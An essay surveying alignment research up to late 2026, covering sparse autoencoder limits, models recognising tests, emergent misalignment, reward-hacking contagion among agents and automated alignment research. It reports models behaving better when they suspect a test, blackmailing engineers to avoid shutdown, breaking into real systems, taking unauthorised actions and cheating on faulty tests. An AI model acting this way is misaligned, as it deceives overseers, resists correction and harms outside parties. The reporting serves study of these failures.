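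Bricken and colleagues did predict the other obstacle, a long tail in which each further improvement in the autoencoder's reconstruction would take more and more features. When they replaced the layer's activations with that reconstruction, a dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features, with a different penalty setting, preserved 94.5 percent. They warned readers not to make too much of these figures because they expected the long tail.

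Such percentages can also sound better than they are. Language models need much more computing power for a small gain in prediction, so a small loss can cancel the gain from most of the computing power used to train them. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually leaves a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

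In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One dictionary had 13 million features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Olah argued that these were only a small fraction of the model's features. The dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the full dictionary would need more than a billion features. Olah thought the rarest features might be effectively impossible to recover without a breakthrough.

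In *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues reported a more awkward fault, which they named *feature absorption*. An autoencoder for Gemma 2, a small Google model, had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It responded to most such words but not to "short", because a separate feature for that word represented its first letter instead.

Suppose a model represents "short" with two patterns at right angles, one for the word and one for its first letter, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder that keeps them apart has a sparsity penalty of 2. If it uses one combined pattern of standard length, it reconstructs "short" equally well with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore makes training favour the dictionary that is harder to interpret.

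Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had published, and their results suggested that changing the dictionary size or penalty strength would not be enough to remove it. Someone who used a "deception" feature as an alarm could therefore miss cases of deception.

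Researchers had foreseen absorption only in general terms. Bricken and colleagues had suspected that correlated features would cause trouble, and the July 2024 update reported that it was easier to check whether a concept is present when its feature is active than whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Absorption is a failure of the second kind, where the concept is present but its feature is inactive.

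A month later, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the error, the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. If the error consisted only of rare features, a larger dictionary would eventually capture it. The study split the error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activations and a part that it cannot. A new autoencoder trained on the second part reconstructed it less accurately and found less interpretable features. Bricken and colleagues had expected the autoencoders to miss rare features, but had not expected error that the method itself handles badly.

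By then researchers also wanted to know whether the features were useful. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly and measure its progress on. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists limitations documented by February 2026, including that autoencoders find features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

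In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights and found mainly features for single words, plus others they could not make sense of. They concluded that training creates richer structure. But in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that automated feature scores were similar for trained and random networks in several settings. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and some earlier results that relied on such scores may need redoing.

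The survey also shows why it is hard to judge how useful autoencoders are. In a test of controlling which language a model writes in, a simple method that works directly on the activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for a version that used an autoencoder. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. In classification tasks, autoencoders lost much of their apparent advantage when researchers compared them with stronger versions of the simpler methods. The 2023 paper had given a partial warning, reporting that its team had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

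Superposition may not be why neurons are hard to interpret, at least in some models. A well-known confusing neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes this to flaws in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that after ordinary improvements, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models too, part of the work on autoencoders addressed a subproblem that did not need solving.

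Anthropic has not abandoned sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, calls them "a valuable tool". But on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the company's interpretability team had shifted substantially from its long-term aim of breaking models into understandable parts towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about demand. Models have misbehaved in real incidents that need investigating, and reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. The shift is therefore only weak evidence that autoencoders failed, although the team might have found it harder to leave its original programme if the work had been going smoothly.

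### Models that recognise a test

Hubinger and others in 2019, and Yudkowsky in 2022, had clearly predicted that models might behave better when they recognise a test.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated auditor. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by citing this work as an influence on his thinking. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a version of Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, with changes to make its test situations more realistic and 70 new scenarios.

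A rate like 13 percent counts only the suspicions that a model puts into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to look for unstated ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The second copy can succeed only if the description carries information about the activation, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

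The gap between what models compute and what they write seems to be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So if models wrote less often that they suspected a test, it would be unclear whether they were noticing fewer tests or mentioning fewer of the ones they noticed.

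A clean result is weaker evidence the more often a model notices that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is badly misaligned. Such a model would misbehave in 5 percent of the test scenarios it didn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it did. A sound model never misbehaves. The developer runs 100 independent scenarios and sees no misbehaviour.

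| Share of scenarios in which a bad model recognises the test | Chance that a bad model passes all 100 | Developer's remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 13% | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The clean result is nearly as informative as before at a recognition rate of 13 percent, but barely lowers the developer's suspicion at 90 percent. The table applies the same recognition rate to every scenario. If the model recognises the dramatic scenarios, where serious misconduct would show up, and misses only the dull ones, the important tests could be worthless even at a low overall rate.

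Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that often suspects it is being tested may be more dangerous when it is wrong.

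In a test by the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately included internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. It is unclear from the replay whether they behave better or are better at recognising this kind of exercise.

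These incidents revealed fewer new problems than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both of the models' faults in earlier system cards. Like Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, the models repeated a kind of mistake their developers already knew about.

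### Training for good conduct

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which showed that narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was, not just how to write bad code.

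Experiments in 2024 had already shown that models which learn to cheat on some tasks may cheat on others, but going from training on code to hostility towards humans was a much larger jump. Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual result highly surprising. This is the best-documented unforeseen finding in the field, because the researchers recorded people's expectations before telling them the result.

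If bad conduct can spread from narrow training, good conduct might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test, but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas also cut misconduct on the test to about zero, although the situations looked quite different.

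Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22 percent to 3 when the training answers included ethical reasoning, but only to 15 when the same answers left it out. It also reports that about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test.

Anthropic's own summary, *Teaching Claude why*, calls some of these techniques surprisingly effective and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. A perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence, though, since later models may recognise it. People had long worried that a model might learn the test instead of the principle, so this part of the finding was broadly predictable, but the success of indirect training was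 a welcome surprise. Lindsey's December update cautions, however, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

All of this research studied one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens when models work together. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. In the basic experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest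 work.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid had predicted that acceptance would drive the copying. It did matter a great deal, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to get past the faulty test. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

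Like the short circuit between two layers of a chip, the problem comes from how sound-looking parts combine, so testing each model alone will miss most of it. A better single-agent test would have revealed part of it, however. When Vaid told single agents that could not see any teammates' work that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. But a tester would have needed some reason to include that statement.

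The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates in ordinary teams of agents could be quite different. Other researchers had already reported in 2026 that cheating can pass between agents, and earlier work had shown that models conform to a group, so Vaid's main result was broadly predictable.

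### AI systems as alignment researchers

The best evidence against a growing backlog comes from AI systems that repair such faults themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, an agent searched the literature, then proposed and tested methods and training data. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the agents improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

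This is strong evidence that AI can speed up repairs, but weaker evidence about hidden subproblems, because people had already identified all ten failures and built public tests for them. The agents working on privacy violations, for example, had three benchmarks. Once researchers have found a hidden subproblem and worked out how to measure it, it becomes the kind of problem these agents handle well, so finding the problem and designing the test may increasingly be the slow part.

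AI systems have shown less skill at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60 percent about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, tested three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

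Vaid's reviewer, by contrast, caught almost every cheat because it checked code against an explicit rule, much as Lean checked the agents' proofs in the classification of finite simple groups. The experts' labels in TASTE are opinions about which proposals are promising, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. But while models score near chance, developers cannot justify letting them choose the research on the grounds that they agree with experts.

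### Sorting the findings by what people had foreseen

| Finding | Closest earlier statement | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Features split as the dictionary grows (2023) | Earlier theory largely neglected strongly correlated features | No |
| Long tail of rare features (2024) | Bricken and colleagues expected it in 2023 | Yes |
| Feature absorption (2024) | The same researchers suspected that correlated features were a gap in the theory | In outline |
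| Error that autoencoders handle badly (2024) | They expected a remainder of rare features | No |
| Weak practical results (2025–26) | They had no satisfactory measure of success | In outline |
| Models recognise tests (2025–26) | Hubinger and others in 2019, Yudkowsky in 2022 | Yes |
| Insecure code leads to general misalignment (2025) | Cheating had spread between related tasks | No |
| Training on test-like cases does not carry over (2026) | Long-standing worry about learning the test | In outline |
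| Cheating spreads between agents (2026) | Models conform to groups | In outline |

By this count, people foresaw two of the nine findings, predicted four in outline and missed three. Several could reasonably go in a different row. The "no" entries are the least certain, because alignment researchers write so many papers and forum posts that somebody may have predicted feature splitting in one that few people read, like the overlooked 1963 finding in the RAND study.

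The list also omits predicted problems that never appeared. Without them, it cannot show how accurate the field's forecasts are, because someone who predicts many problems will be right about a few.

General warnings do little to help researchers plan specific tasks. In 2023, a researcher could know that correlated features might cause trouble without knowing that a "starts with S" feature would fail to activate on the word "short". Such warnings are more useful for deciding how much extra time to set aside.

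### Why counting discoveries proves little

The number of findings, nine in about three years, mostly reflects how many people are looking. Suppose ten researchers solve 20 problems in a year and discover 10 new ones. A few years later, 40 researchers solve 80 and discover 40. Discoveries have quadrupled, but the field still finds one new problem for every two it solves. If funding then falls and the remaining researchers solve 20 problems while discovering 20, discoveries have halved, but the outlook is worse because the field now finds a new problem for every one it solves.

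The discovery ratio, the number of new problems per problem solved, is much more informative, especially if researchers track it over time. Olah's July 2024 update provides a rough example. He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed perhaps by scaling up and, a distant third, superposition in attention, a part of the model. Researchers then made significant progress on superposition, and he now listed five hurdles. At most two could have carried over from the old list, so at least three were new, while one problem had been only partly solved.

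A ratio of three would be alarming if it lasted, but it comes from one person's list at two moments. Olah was also optimistic, because he thought that superposition had often made later problems hard to investigate, whereas the new hurdles did not necessarily block one another and researchers could work on them in parallel. One would expect a burst of discoveries after removing a problem that masked others. At least one hurdle, *interference weights*, proved lasting. These are misleading connections that arise because features overlap, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) called them a central issue for anyone trying to explain a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example.

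Measuring the ratio properly would require agreement on what counts as one problem. *ClasSAE* (2026), which proposes a new kind of autoencoder, mentions several documented faults, including absorption, unexplained error and dictionaries that change from one training run to the next. It suggests that these may stem partly from a single cause, the lack of any outside signal to indicate which features are useful. One repair might fix them all, or each might need its own, so they could count as one problem or several.

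Researchers would also have to decide how to count problems that disappear when a team changes its method. Absorption, for example, matters only to teams that use sparse autoencoders. A team that stops using them no longer has to deal with absorption, but it has not solved the problem and still needs another way to see inside a model. Counting such problems as solved would make the ratio look better each time a team gave up on an approach.

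Recent years will also look better than they should because the faults in a repair take time to appear. Researchers have had three years to find the faults in a repair from 2023, but only a few weeks for one from November 2026. Suppose every repair eventually exposes one new problem, half of them within a year and the rest in the year after. The ratio of new problems to repairs will be 1 for repairs at least two years old and 0.5 for year-old repairs, even though nothing has improved. A fair comparison would count only the problems each repair exposed in its first year.
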